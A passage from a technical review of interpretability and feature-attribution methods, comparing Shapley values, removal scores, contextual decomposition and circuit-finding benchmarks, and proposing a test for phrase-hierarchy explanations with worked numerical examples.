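Accuracy of 100% also does not prove that the network learned to pair brackets, because it could solve the task by counting them. Each corrupted string differs from a well-formed one by a single bracket, so the numbers of opening and closing brackets are unequal for at least one type. The scores of 1.00 suggest that this network did learn the pairs. A network that only counted would treat all closing brackets of one type as interchangeable, so a method that relies on its outputs could not pick out the right one every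 time.

Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians consistently fail to find the right pairs, which is true for brackets but not for the first language, where each scored 1.00 with a suitable reference input. Archipelago may do poorly on brackets partly because it merges overlapping pairs, which can remove the distinction between them that this metric measures.

The test excludes contextual decomposition and the methods derived from it, such as ACD and HEDGE, because these can only group adjacent symbols. It therefore measures whether methods find pairs, not whether they build accurate trees. A fuller test of phrase hierarchies could use the same metric.

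### From brackets to English sentences

Jumelet and Zuidema then trained RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, to judge whether English sentences are grammatically acceptable, and applied several of the methods to it. They got the expected pairs from a parser, which linked each word to its parent, the word it depends on grammatically. In "I mixed the sugar", the parent of "sugar" is "mixed".

The results changed considerably. The table compares zeros with replacements drawn together from real strings or sentences.

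| Method | Brackets, zeros | Brackets, real strings | Sentences, zeros | Sentences, real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| SII | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| STII | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

Zeros were clearly worse for brackets but better for sentences. Group ablation with padding tokens scored highest on sentences, at 0.76. A researcher who chose group ablation with real text based on the bracket results would have got a score no better than chance on sentences.

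However, the parser's links are not ground truth about RoBERTa. The network may evaluate a sentence without using them, or may also use other relationships. Words are also often next to their parents, so a method that ranked the nearest words first would probably score above 0.5 without using the network. Jumelet and Zuidema do not treat the sentence scores as a measure of fidelity.

They ask whether a result from a small, controlled model can support a claim about a large language model, and call this open question the "Attribution Generalisation problem". The results of their own experiment have two possible explanations. Either tests on the artificial languages failed to predict how well the methods would work on English, or the predictions were correct and RoBERTa uses less grammatical structure than expected.

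### Whether results carry over

Researchers usually defend small models as a minimum standard. Lindner and colleagues describe tests on compiled networks in this way, and Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the correct circuits in their networks will not be faithful on the most advanced language models. On this view, failing such a test is enough to reject a method, although passing it proves little.

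Several results suggest that a method's failure on these networks can also mislead. Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of their networks. One of them, edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, performed poorly. The gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained the networks until they met both internal requirements perfectly. A method that fails for this reason might do better on an ordinary network. The zero gradients in Hao's bracket network also came from weights set by hand. Zeros were a poor reference input for brackets but a good one for RoBERTa.

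ACDC tests connections by replacing their values, while Subnetwork Probing learns which components it can switch off. ACDC performed better (p ≈ 0.0004), although earlier comparisons, which relied largely on circuits that people had mapped by hand, had found little difference between the two. EAP with integrated gradients did not differ significantly from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues conclude that it is as good, but a test on 16 networks could easily have missed a modest difference.

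Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared circuit-finding methods on four real language models, from GPT-2 Small to a Llama model with eight billion parameters. Nobody knows the correct circuits in these models, so the benchmark uses a removal test on internal components. It keeps the proposed circuit C, gives everything else the values from an altered prompt, and computes

faithfulness = [m(C) - m(∅)] / [m(N) - m(∅)]

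where m measures the model's preference for the right answer, N is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. If m is 4 for the whole model, 0 for the empty circuit and 3 for the proposed one, faithfulness is 0.75. To avoid favouring one circuit size, the benchmark averages over many.

Methods based on attribution and methods that learn which components to keep did best. This agrees with the strong result for EAP with integrated gradients on the semi-synthetic networks but conflicts with the weak result for Subnetwork Probing. The studies used different metrics and different versions of the methods, so neither the agreement nor the conflict is conclusive. Mueller and colleagues also trained a fifth model with a known circuit, so they could score the methods against it.

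*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a competition on the same benchmark, in which combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions improved the faithfulness curve. A better faithfulness curve does not necessarily mean that a method has found the correct circuit.

As described above, Karvonen and colleagues found in 2026 that tools that had worked on planted behaviours did not help them predict natural ones. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. Without such circuits, researchers can't directly measure how well scores on artificial networks predict accuracy on real ones.

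Researchers can still test a method on increasingly realistic models to find where its results stop holding. *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of handcrafted networks for testing attribution methods, also includes trained networks for comparison, but cautions that performance on handcrafted networks may not carry over to practice. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses real language models and takes its ground truth from grammar, since the subject of a sentence determines the form of its verb. A method that does well at each stage, from handwritten weights to a real model, has stronger support than one that has passed at only one stage, although the evidence becomes less certain as the models become more realistic.

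### Contextual decomposition in transformers

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* applies the method behind ACD to transformers, which required new rules for attention. An attention head compares a query from one token with keys from others, turns the matches into weights, and uses the weights to average the tokens' values. The method computes weights from only the β parts of the queries and keys, multiplies them by the β parts of the values, and assigns everything else to γ.

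For example, suppose a token has a weight of 0.7 and a value of 2, so it contributes 1.4. If the β parts alone give a weight of 0.5 and a value of 1.5, then β receives 0.75 and γ receives the remaining 0.65.

To find a circuit, the researchers use β to represent an attention head's deviation from its average output rather than a phrase. They trace β forward, keep the heads that most influence the output, and then look for earlier heads that influence those.

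Researchers compared the results of a new method for finding circuits with circuits that others had mapped by hand for three tasks. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The others are comparing numbers and completing documentation for computer code. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.97, which means that an attention head from the hand-mapped circuit outranked one from outside it 97% of the time. ACDC, an earlier method, did no better and often took hours, whereas the new method took seconds.

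This is good evidence that the decomposition finds much the same heads as careful manual work. But Lindner and colleagues warn that manual circuits can be incomplete or inaccurate even after careful analysis, and the paper calls the ones it used an "imperfect reference standard". The researchers therefore also measured faithfulness. Their circuits matched the full model's performance with fewer heads than EAP needed, though the manual circuits did better than circuits of the same size from either method.

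The comparison provides less support for phrase scores. When ranking attention heads, the method uses the size of β relative to γ and ignores the sign, so a head that works against the right answer can rank as highly as one that supports it. That is useful for finding circuits, but a phrase hierarchy has to show whether "not" strengthens "very good" or reverses it. The experiments also scored only attention heads, so they do not show whether the new rules would give accurate phrase scores for a transformer.

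## Why a correct explanation is hard to define

The eight rows of the toy table completely describe how that model responds to deletions. They still don't settle how much "good" contributes to the output of -3 for "not very good". The keep-only score compares "good" with empty text, which gives 2 - 0 = 2. The removal score compares the whole phrase with "not very", which gives -3 - (-1) = -2. The Shapley value averages the change that "good" makes over the six orders in which the words could arrive:

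| Order of arrival | Output before "good" | Output after "good" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, not, very | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| good, very, not | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| not, good, very | -1 | -2 | -1 |
| very, good, not | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| not, very, good | -1 | -3 | -2 |
| very, not, good | -1 | -3 | -2 |

The changes add up to 2, so the Shapley value is 2/6, or 1/3.

All three numbers are correct. The 2 is the model's response to "good" alone, the -2 is the effect of removing "good" from this phrase, and the 1/3 is a share of the output, calculated so that the three words' shares add up to -3. Knowing a model completely therefore doesn't provide a ground truth for explanations of it. Someone first has to specify what the explanation claims, which involves at least four choices.

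### The model, the training procedure or the task

Whether a highlight is correct can depend on whether it is meant to explain one trained model, the procedure that trained it, or the task. The earlier classifier relies on "dull" and ignores "lifeless", although the two words always occur together. Another training run with a different random start could produce a classifier that does the reverse. Highlighting only "dull" is therefore correct for the first classifier but misleading about the training procedure, which picked between the two words by chance. It is also incomplete as an explanation of the task, because both words mark a bad review.

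*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For the two classifiers, a faithful ranking must put "dull" first for one and "lifeless" first for the other, so it changes from run to run. A ranking that stays the same either is wrong about one classifier or leaves the two words unordered, which makes it incomplete.

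Shapley values come in two versions that reflect this choice. Both depend on what the model would output if some features were missing. The interventional version fills in the missing features without regard to those present, while the observational version uses values that tend to occur alongside those present. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two agree only when the features are independent.

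For example, suppose a model outputs a person's waist size and never receives their body mass index. The two measurements are normally distributed with an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and this person scores 1 on both. The interventional version gives waist size 1 and body mass index 0. In the observational version, learning only the body mass index raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, but learning it after the waist size changes nothing. Averaging the two orders gives body mass index 0.4 and waist size 0.6.

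Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The observational version gave credit to body mass index, which the model didn't use. They argue that neither version is right in general, and support this with two experiments:

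- **Loans:** they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the top ones, up to ten, to their averages. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much more. An applicant wants to know about the lender's model, so the explanation should be true to the model.
- **Genes:** they simulated patients' responses to a drug as the sum of 40 genes' activity plus noise, and trained a sparse linear model on 1,000 genes. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40. A biologist wants to know about the disease, so the explanation should be true to the data.

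The loan result was bound to favour the interventional version. In a linear model, that version scores a feature as its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the model's output changes when the feature is set to its average. The gene result is more informative because the right answers came from the simulation, not from either method.

### What stands in for a missing word

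The removal score of -2 for "good" assumes that removing a word means deleting it. If the word is replaced instead, the sign of its score can depend on the replacement. Suppose the model outputs 1 for "not very bad" and -4 for "not very great". Then "good" scores -3 - 1 = -4 compared with "bad", and -3 - (-4) = 1 compared with "great".

Sarpong and Commey list common reference inputs, including zeros, the average input, a random training example, and something suited to the material, such as a blurred image or a paraphrase. Each changes the question, since zeros may represent nothing a user has in mind, while a paraphrase isolates the effect of wording. In the tests on bracket strings, the same method could find or miss the true pairs depending on the reference input.

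### Who gets the credit for an interaction

The toy output can be broken down exactly into the effects of single words and the extra effects of combining them:

| Words | Effect |
|---|---|
| not | -1 |
| very | 0 |
| good | 2 |
| not + very | 0 |
| not + good | -3 |
| very + good | 1 |
| not + very + good | -2 |
| Total | -3 |

Four of these effects involve "good": 2 for the word alone, -3 and 1 for its pairs, and -2 for all three words together. The keep-only score includes only the 2. The removal score includes all four effects in full, which gives -2. The Shapley value includes the 2, half of each pair's effect and a third of the three-word effect, which gives 2 - 1.5 + 0.5 - 0.67 = 0.33. The three values for "good" therefore differ only in how much of each interaction they include.

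Unequal shares can also make the scores add up. Since "not" causes the reversal, one could assign it every interaction that involves it and split only the interaction between "very" and "good". "Not" would then score -6, "very" 0.5 and "good" 2.5, for a total of -3. Mathematicians have proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies certain axioms, but this is a reason to use it only if one accepts those axioms. Sarpong and Commey write that when two methods disagree, asking which one is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

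A phrase hierarchy can avoid part of this problem by showing the interaction of -5 between "not" and "very good" without dividing it between them. But it still needs a score for "very good". That score is 3 if the phrase is kept alone, -2 if it is measured by removing the phrase, and 0.5 if the interaction is split equally with "not".

### This sentence or an average over many

A phrase's score can describe its effect in one sentence or its usual effect. Jin and colleagues chose the usual effect. Their Sampling and Occlusion method approximates a phrase's removal score averaged over all the texts that contain it:

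φ(p) = E[s(x) - s(x without p) | x contains p]

In the toy model, the removal score of "good" is 2 when it appears alone, 3 after "very", -1 after "not" and -2 after "not very". The average depends on how common each context is:

| Collection of texts | good | very good | not good | not very good | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly praise | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 1.65 |
| Mostly complaints | 20% | 10% | 40% | 30% | -0.3 |

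The model is the same in both rows. Someone could also check a score against the wrong collection and blame the method. Most phrases are too rare in the training texts for a reliable average, so Jin and colleagues sample contexts from a language model. Their scores therefore depend partly on the language model.

They use the phrase "not interesting" to show why they want an average. Removing "interesting" makes the phrase less negative, so the word's removal score is negative. That score is accurate for someone editing the sentence, but it would be a poor summary of what the model has learned about "interesting".

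### What adding up costs

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large group of methods, a positive score doesn't reliably mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero doesn't reliably mean that the feature doesn't matter. Many users expect scores to have these meanings. The result covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A complete method gives scores that sum to the model's output minus its average output on the reference inputs. If the model is a sum of functions of single features, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

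A model with one feature shows the problem. The feature's value is 10, the reference value is 0, and three possible models all output 0 at 0 and 5 at 10:

- The output of model A rises steadily the whole way.
- The output of model B rises to 6 at 8 and then falls.
- The output of model C rises to 5 at 8 and then stays flat.

A complete method must give the feature a score of 5 - 0 = 5 in all three. But increasing the feature slightly from 10 would raise A's output, lower B's and leave C's unchanged.

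The theorem generalises this. A user has two descriptions of how the output might change as one feature moves within a small range around its actual value, and has to choose between them using only the scores. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the worst-case model. For any complete and linear method,

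specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing. The theorem needs two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and at least some of the reference values are outside the range the user is asking about.
2. The possible models include every one that behaves as described within that range and is made of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size with ReLU units satisfy this.

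The proof shows that, for any behaviour within the range and any score, there is a model with both. The model's behaviour far from that range, near the reference input, can always be adjusted to produce the score.

A word that is either present or absent doesn't satisfy the first assumption. Bilodeau and colleagues expect their result to extend to discrete features, but only those with more than a few possible values. The misreading can still happen with words. For example, "good" has a Shapley value of 1/3 in "not very good", but deleting it raises the output from -3 to -1.

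A worst-case theorem also cannot show whether trained networks behave this badly, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They moved features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores predicted the direction of the change in output or which features mattered. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. These results partly match the theory, which shows that a gradient can reliably detect whether an output is sensitive to a feature if the range is small enough.

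The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary, which says that no attribution method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties at once. SHAP has both properties, and its score of 5 in the example correctly describes the difference between 0 and 10. The mistake is using that score to answer a question about what happens near 10.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The calculation assumes that the output can't change faster than the features do. Two runs are enough to answer a question about deleting one phrase from one sentence.

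### Features that only cancel noise

Suppose a critic's rating equals a film's quality minus the critic's harshness, and harshness is unrelated to quality. A model that receives the rating and the harshness can recover the quality exactly by adding them. If a good film has a quality of 1 and the critic has a harshness of 3, the rating is -2 and the model computes -2 + 3 = 1.

With zero as the reference input, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both assign a score of -2 to the rating and 3 to the harshness. The largest score goes to harshness, which by itself provides no information about whether the film is good. Statisticians call harshness a suppressor variable because it improves a prediction by removing noise from another feature.

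The arithmetic comes from Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, who give a less tidy example too. One feature carries the class plus noise, and the other carries only noise that is correlated with it. The best linear model gives the two features weights in the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = -c × s₁ / s₂

where c is the correlation between the two noises and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. With the variances of 0.8 and 0.5 that they use in an illustration, a correlation of 0.8 would give the pure-noise feature slightly more weight than the informative one.

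The statistical association property is a proposed requirement that a feature get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. Gradients, LRP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and the usual forms of SHAP all violate it in these examples. Deletion tests don't detect the problem. Setting the critic's harshness to zero changes the output from 1 to -2, so the method that gave harshness the highest score does well on a deletion test.

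The examples show that a highlighted feature doesn't necessarily reveal something about the world. Similarly, in an audit of a lender's model, a high score for a protected attribute doesn't show whether the model discriminates or uses the attribute to correct for a related bias in another feature.

They are less damaging if the question is how the model computes its output, because this model does add the harshness. Haufe and colleagues reply that "using a feature" is unclear here, since the model's output is statistically independent of harshness. Both descriptions are accurate. If the critic became harsher, the rating would fall and the output would stay the same, but if someone edited only the harshness field, the output would change.

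Taken literally, the property would also rule out some correct scores. Suppose a text is positive when exactly one of two code words is present, and each word appears at random in half the texts. Neither word alone is associated with the label, so both would have to score zero, even though together they determine it. Scoring the two words as a pair could avoid this, which is a reason to score groups of words.

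### Measures that contradict each other

The open choices affect the tests as well as the explanations. Shanklin and colleagues proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, three of the measures used in removal tests, can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses a model with four features that outputs 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. With only two features present, the output is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, and 6 for features 3 and 4.

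| Explanation (scores for features 1 to 4) | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores better on one measure. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, so its infidelity is zero when the test removes features one at a time. But feature 1 has most of its effect in combination with features 3 and 4, so keeping only features 1 and 2 preserves almost none of the model's output. The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its output.

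Shanklin and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for the measure that captures what faithfulness really means. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate. On its own, a highlighted phrase could mean either that the prediction depends on those words or that they are enough to produce it. A list of scores could be a set of predicted changes, a ranking, or a way to pick the top few features.

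They describe a measure by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good result in each comparison, and how to combine the results. Comprehensiveness, for example, compares the original only with a version that has the highlighted words removed, and counts a larger fall in the model's predicted probability as better. They fit eight existing measures into this scheme and argue that the choices have to be justified by how the explanation will be used.

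The test case is the Wells Fargo procedure for explaining loan refusals, which uses Shapley values to break down the difference between the refused applicant's risk score and an approved applicant's.

The reasons given for a refusal can depend on which approved applicant is used for comparison. A short credit history may be the main difference between a refused applicant and an excellent one, but someone who barely passed may have a history just as short. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the pass mark, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, and the applicant needs to know where the application fell short. One example method in the official interpretation of Regulation B also compares applicants with those at or just above the passing score, but the regulation doesn't require this, and the other example uses the average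 of all applicants. The bank's researchers allow several references, but their illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

The use of the notice does less to settle how to divide interactions. Equal shares avoid counting a joint effect twice, but in the case described earlier, where two factors raise the risk score by 4 only in combination, they push both factors off a two-reason notice. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix that case and fail in another, where a penalty of 4 applies if either factor is bad:

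| The 4 points apply when | Fall from correcting one factor | Fall from correcting both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| both factors are bad | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| at least one factor is bad | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Two applicants with identical Shapley values would need opposite advice. Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule that handles both cases. They conclude that a lender using Shapley values must explain why shares of responsibility should decide which reasons appear on the notice.

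The framework makes a lender's choices visible, but it leaves the choice open when the purpose of an explanation supports two answers. A developer could exploit that freedom by trying several measures and reporting the most flattering one, a risk that Haufe and colleagues mention. Stating and justifying the choices before running the test would reduce this risk.

### Scoring explanations without an ideal answer

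Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, reject comparing explanations with an ideal one. They want a measure that allows the best explanation to differ between inputs and between models, and that does not depend on how the model treats unrealistic inputs.

They object to benchmarks that use a linear model's weights as the ideal explanation for every input. Suppose the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. Measures that check only the order and signs of the scores give full marks to any explanation that scores both features positively and the first one higher. The same explanations would get full marks if the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, where the second feature hardly matters, or 0.99 and 0.98, where it matters almost as much as the first.

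The criticism of these benchmarks is sound, but it doesn't show that ground truth is impossible. The measures fail to distinguish the models because they ignore the sizes of the scores. For a linear model, the ideal explanation can vary with the input. If the explanation is meant to give how much a feature moved the output compared with the average, the right answer is the feature's weight times its distance from its average, which changes with the input and the model.

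Their alternative, AXE, treats an explanation as good if the features it ranks highest can predict the model's output. It works as follows:

1. Take one input and the n features with the largest scores in its explanation, ignoring signs.
2. Find the k examples in the dataset that are most similar to the input on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the input from its outputs for those examples.
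4. Repeat for every input and report the share of correct predictions.

In their illustration, the data form four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (-2, 2), (-2, -2) and (2, -2), and the model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is positive. If an explanation of the point (2, 2) names the first feature, the neighbours come from the two clusters on the right, where the model always outputs 1, so the prediction is correct. If it names the second feature, the neighbours come from the two upper clusters, where about half the outputs are 0, and the explanation scores about 0.5. A test that changes the named feature slightly would give both explanations a score of zero, because small changes never cross the boundary.

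Rawal and colleagues also tested AXE on the attack by Slack and colleagues described earlier, which can hide discrimination from explanation methods. In ten set-ups based on credit and crime data, AXE always scored explanations that named the protected attribute above those that named a decoy. A measure that alters the important features failed in three of the ten, and one that alters the unimportant features failed in seven. AXE has an advantage here because it uses only real inputs, and the attack does not disguise the model's behaviour on those.

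The main weakness of AXE is that a feature can predict a model's output without influencing it. If "dull" and "lifeless" always occur together, AXE gives a highlight on "lifeless" the same score as one on "dull", even for a classifier that ignores "lifeless". The attack would probably have been harder to detect if the decoy had been a close proxy for the protected attribute.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, apply AXE to groups of models that make similar predictions in different ways. They argue that a single ideal explanation hides the differences between such models, and that a measure should reveal them. But AXE uses only a model's outputs on the dataset, so if two models agree on every example there, any explanation gets the same score for both, however differently they work. In the terms used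 by Chen, Janizek and colleagues, AXE is closer to being true to the data than to the model.

AXE can also be coarse for a single prediction, because with five neighbours each one accounts for 0.2 of the score. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, with n = 4 and k = 5, SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and gradients 0.4. AXE was designed for tables and yes-or-no outputs, and text would be harder because most phrases are too rare to have five close neighbours.

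### Fixing the claim first

Researchers who build tests with known answers can accept most of these arguments. They reply that an explanation has a correct answer once someone specifies what it is meant to measure. The question "How much does 'good' matter?" has many answers, but "How much does the output fall if someone deletes 'good' from this phrase?" has only one, -2, so a method that gives 1/3 as its answer to the second question is wrong.

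Haufe and colleagues propose that developers should first find out what the users of an explanation need to know, turn that into a formal problem, and design a method to solve it. Developers should then analyse the method mathematically and test it on data with known answers, and only then improve secondary qualities such as stability. The Pattern method was built to meet a formal requirement of this kind. It relates a linear model's output to each feature separately, so in their examples it gives suppressors a score of zero.

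The other positions are closer to this one than they seem. Bilodeau and colleagues also want users to define the task first, and Shanklin and colleagues say that people can make definite judgments of faithfulness once they have specified the claim. The main disagreement is with Rawal and colleagues, who would judge every explanation by how well it predicts the model's outputs. That standard also tests a fixed claim, and it is reasonable for someone who wants to predict how a model will behave on familiar inputs.

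Running the model gives the exact effect of a single deletion, so no explanation method is needed for that. But a long sentence has too many combinations of words to run the model on all of them, and a user may want a short summary of how the words combine. A method is useful if it approximates the exact answer with far fewer runs or presents it in a form that people can use. Testers can check its accuracy on inputs short enough for the full calculation.

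Specifying what an explanation claims doesn't fully solve the problem. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can formally prove that a definition matches what users meant, and recommend that people from several disciplines agree on it. Some claims are also about the world outside the model. A loan applicant may want to know which change would make them less likely to default, rather than which would satisfy the lender's model. Answering that generally requires knowing what causes default, which observational data alone can't fully determine, so even complete access to the model would not provide the ground truth.

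## A test for phrase hierarchies

A phrase tree can give a phrase the wrong score, show one phrase supporting another that it actually reverses, or join the wrong words. None of the tests described so far checks for all three errors against known answers. Deletion tests flatten a tree into a ranked list of words, and Jumelet and Zuidema scored only pairs of symbols. Sun's thesis sorts highlights into single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans, but does not include trees.

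Researchers could assemble a fuller test from published parts:

1. State what a node's score claims.
2. Train a network on a rule that combines words in a known way, such as negation.
3. Check that the network learned the rule.
4. Run the network on combinations of the input's words to get exact target scores.
5. Score the node values, the sign of each interaction and the grouping separately, and compare them with controls.

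No published study appears to have run all five steps. *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) came closest by comparing trees against known groupings. But the models in that experiment were logical formulas, and the comparison covered only the groupings.

### Choosing the claim

A phrase can have several correct scores, so the tester has to choose which one the tree should show. The worked example below mostly uses the keep-only score. *XAI-Units* instead uses a removal score for some of its handwritten networks, where the correct score is the fall in output when a feature changes to a reference value of zero. Exact calculation doesn't settle the choice, because the software in *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) can compute 18 different interaction indices and related quantities from the same table of outputs.

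*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes defining faithfulness by two conditions. The scores must predict the effects of a stated family of changes to the input, within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have included inputs changed in that way. For keep-only scores, the changed inputs are fragments such as "very". Running the model shows exactly what it outputs for "very", whether or not its training included such fragments. The training condition matters more when someone uses that output to infer how the model handles "very" in normal sentences.

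### A rule with known amounts

Rule-based sentiment analysis already has suitable rules. *Universal, Unsupervised (Rule-Based), Uncovered Sentiment Analysis* (2016) defines intensifiers as words that strengthen or weaken the sentiment of a word or phrase by a set factor. In an example from *How Important is Syntactic Parsing Accuracy?* (2017), "very" amplifies "clean", and "not" then shifts the sentiment of the whole phrase "a very clean animal".

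A planted version could work like this:

- A positive word is worth 2 and a negative word -2.
- An intensifier multiplies the phrase it modifies by 1.5.
- A negator moves the phrase's score 4 points towards the opposite sign.
- "But" halves the score of everything before it.

Under these rules, "very good" scores 3 and "not very good" scores -1. In "not very good but funny", the score for "not very good" rises to -0.5 and "funny" adds 2, for a total of 1.5.

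In the toy model, "not" reverses the sign of the scores for "good" and "very good", and "very" multiplies a score by 1.5. These two operations give the same result in either order, so we can't tell from the output whether "not" applies to "very good" or "very" applies to "not good". A planted negator should therefore shift the score instead of reversing its sign. With a 4-point shift, applying "not" to "very good" gives -1, while applying "very" to "not good" gives -3.

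The planted words should be invented, as in the experiments by Bastings and colleagues, because a pretrained network already has associations with "good" and "not". The network should also learn to output the number itself, because class labels would not determine the size of its outputs.

To meet the training condition above, the tester should include fragments in the training data. Training on fragments requires a convention for a negator with nothing to negate, and it makes the network less like an ordinary classifier.

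As well as the usual planted-rule checks, the tester should compare the network's outputs with the rule's numbers on new sentences. The tester should measure the error separately for negation, intensifiers, "but" and their combinations, because a low average error could hide a failure on nested phrases.

Even if its outputs were perfect, the network might not combine the words in the planted order. It could first merge "not very" into a single operation that multiplies by 1.5 and subtracts 4, then apply that operation to "good". The ground truth is therefore less certain for the grouping than for the node values. One remedy would be to train the network to hold the value of "very good" in a known component, using the technique Gupta and colleagues developed for compiled programs.

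### Exact targets

For a short input, the tester can run the network on every subset of the words. Ten words have 1,024 subsets and sixteen have 65,536. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues did this for sentences of up to 10 words, and Jumelet and Zuidema computed exact interactions for sentences of up to 14 words. Muschalik and colleagues evaluated every subset in advance for benchmark problems with up to 16 parts, so other researchers can reuse the results.

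The tester also has to decide how to handle the missing words. *SVARM-IQ* (2024) deletes them, which shortens the sentence, while Zhang, Zhou and colleagues replace them with padding. Both methods give exact targets, but the targets can differ between them.

Only the grouping target depends on the planted rule. The targets for node values and signs come from the network's own outputs, so they remain correct even if the network learned the rule imperfectly.

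### Scoring the nodes

The toy model shows how much the choice of target matters. The tree joins "very" to "good", then adds "not". The table compares four ways of scoring the tree's nodes. "Summed Shapley" adds up the Shapley values of a phrase's words. The contextual decomposition scores come from the five-unit network described earlier.

| Node | Keep-only | Removal | Summed Shapley | Contextual decomposition |
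|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | -1 | -6 | -3.17 | -1.83 |
| very | 0 | -1 | -0.17 | -0.33 |
| good | 2 | -2 | 0.33 | 1.17 |
| very good | 3 | -2 | 0.17 | 2.17 |
| not very good | -3 | -3 | -3 | -3 |
| **Mean error if keep-only is the target** | 0 | 3.0 | 1.37 | 0.57 |
| **Mean error if removal is the target** | 3.0 | 0 | 1.63 | 2.43 |

Removal scores and keep-only scores differ by an average of 3.0, so either one has that average error when the other is the target. This error doesn't count against a method that was never presented as a way to estimate the target.

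All four columns agree on the whole phrase, so including it makes every method look better. Without it, the mean errors against the keep-only target rise to 3.75 for removal scores, 1.71 for summed Shapley values and 0.71 for contextual decomposition. A blank tree, with zero at each of the other four nodes, would have an error of 1.5. Summed Shapley values do slightly worse than this, which is not apparent from the five-node average. A test should leave out the whole phrase and report the error of a blank tree for comparison.

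Contextual decomposition does well here, but its error at "very good" would rise from 0.83 to 2.83 with the alternative weights given earlier, which leave every output unchanged. This is a fair criticism of the method as an estimate of the keep-only score. Its defenders could reply that it measures how the network computes the output, but then they would need to specify a different target.

### Scoring the joins

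A reader can work out the interaction at each join by subtracting the scores of the two parts from the score of the joined phrase:

| Join | Keep-only | Removal | Summed Shapley | Contextual decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very + good | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.33 |
| not + very good | -5 | 5 | 0 | -3.33 |

Removal scores give the second interaction the wrong sign. The score of -6 for "not" already includes the whole interaction of -5, and so does the score of -2 for "very good". Subtracting both scores from the total removes the interaction twice, although the total contains it only once, so the result is +5 instead of -5. The tree would then appear to show "not" reinforcing "very good". Summed Shapley values always give an interaction of zero because they are additive.

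The sign can also depend on which other words are present. "Very" and "good" have an interaction of 3 - 0 - 2 = 1 on their own, but with "not" present it becomes

-3 - (-1) - (-2) + (-1) = -1

The Shapley Interaction Index averages the two and gives exactly zero, so a tester has to state the context as well as the sign. For keep-only scores, the natural choice is the interaction with no other words present.

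The sign score is then the share of joins with the correct sign. Joins with a target close to zero should not count, since a tiny error could flip the sign. The tester should set the cut-off for "close to zero" before running any explanation method.

### Scoring the grouping

Parsing researchers compare trees by the phrases they contain. Precision is the share of phrases in the proposed tree that are also in the correct tree, and recall is the share of phrases in the correct tree that the proposed tree finds. The unlabelled F1 score combines them:

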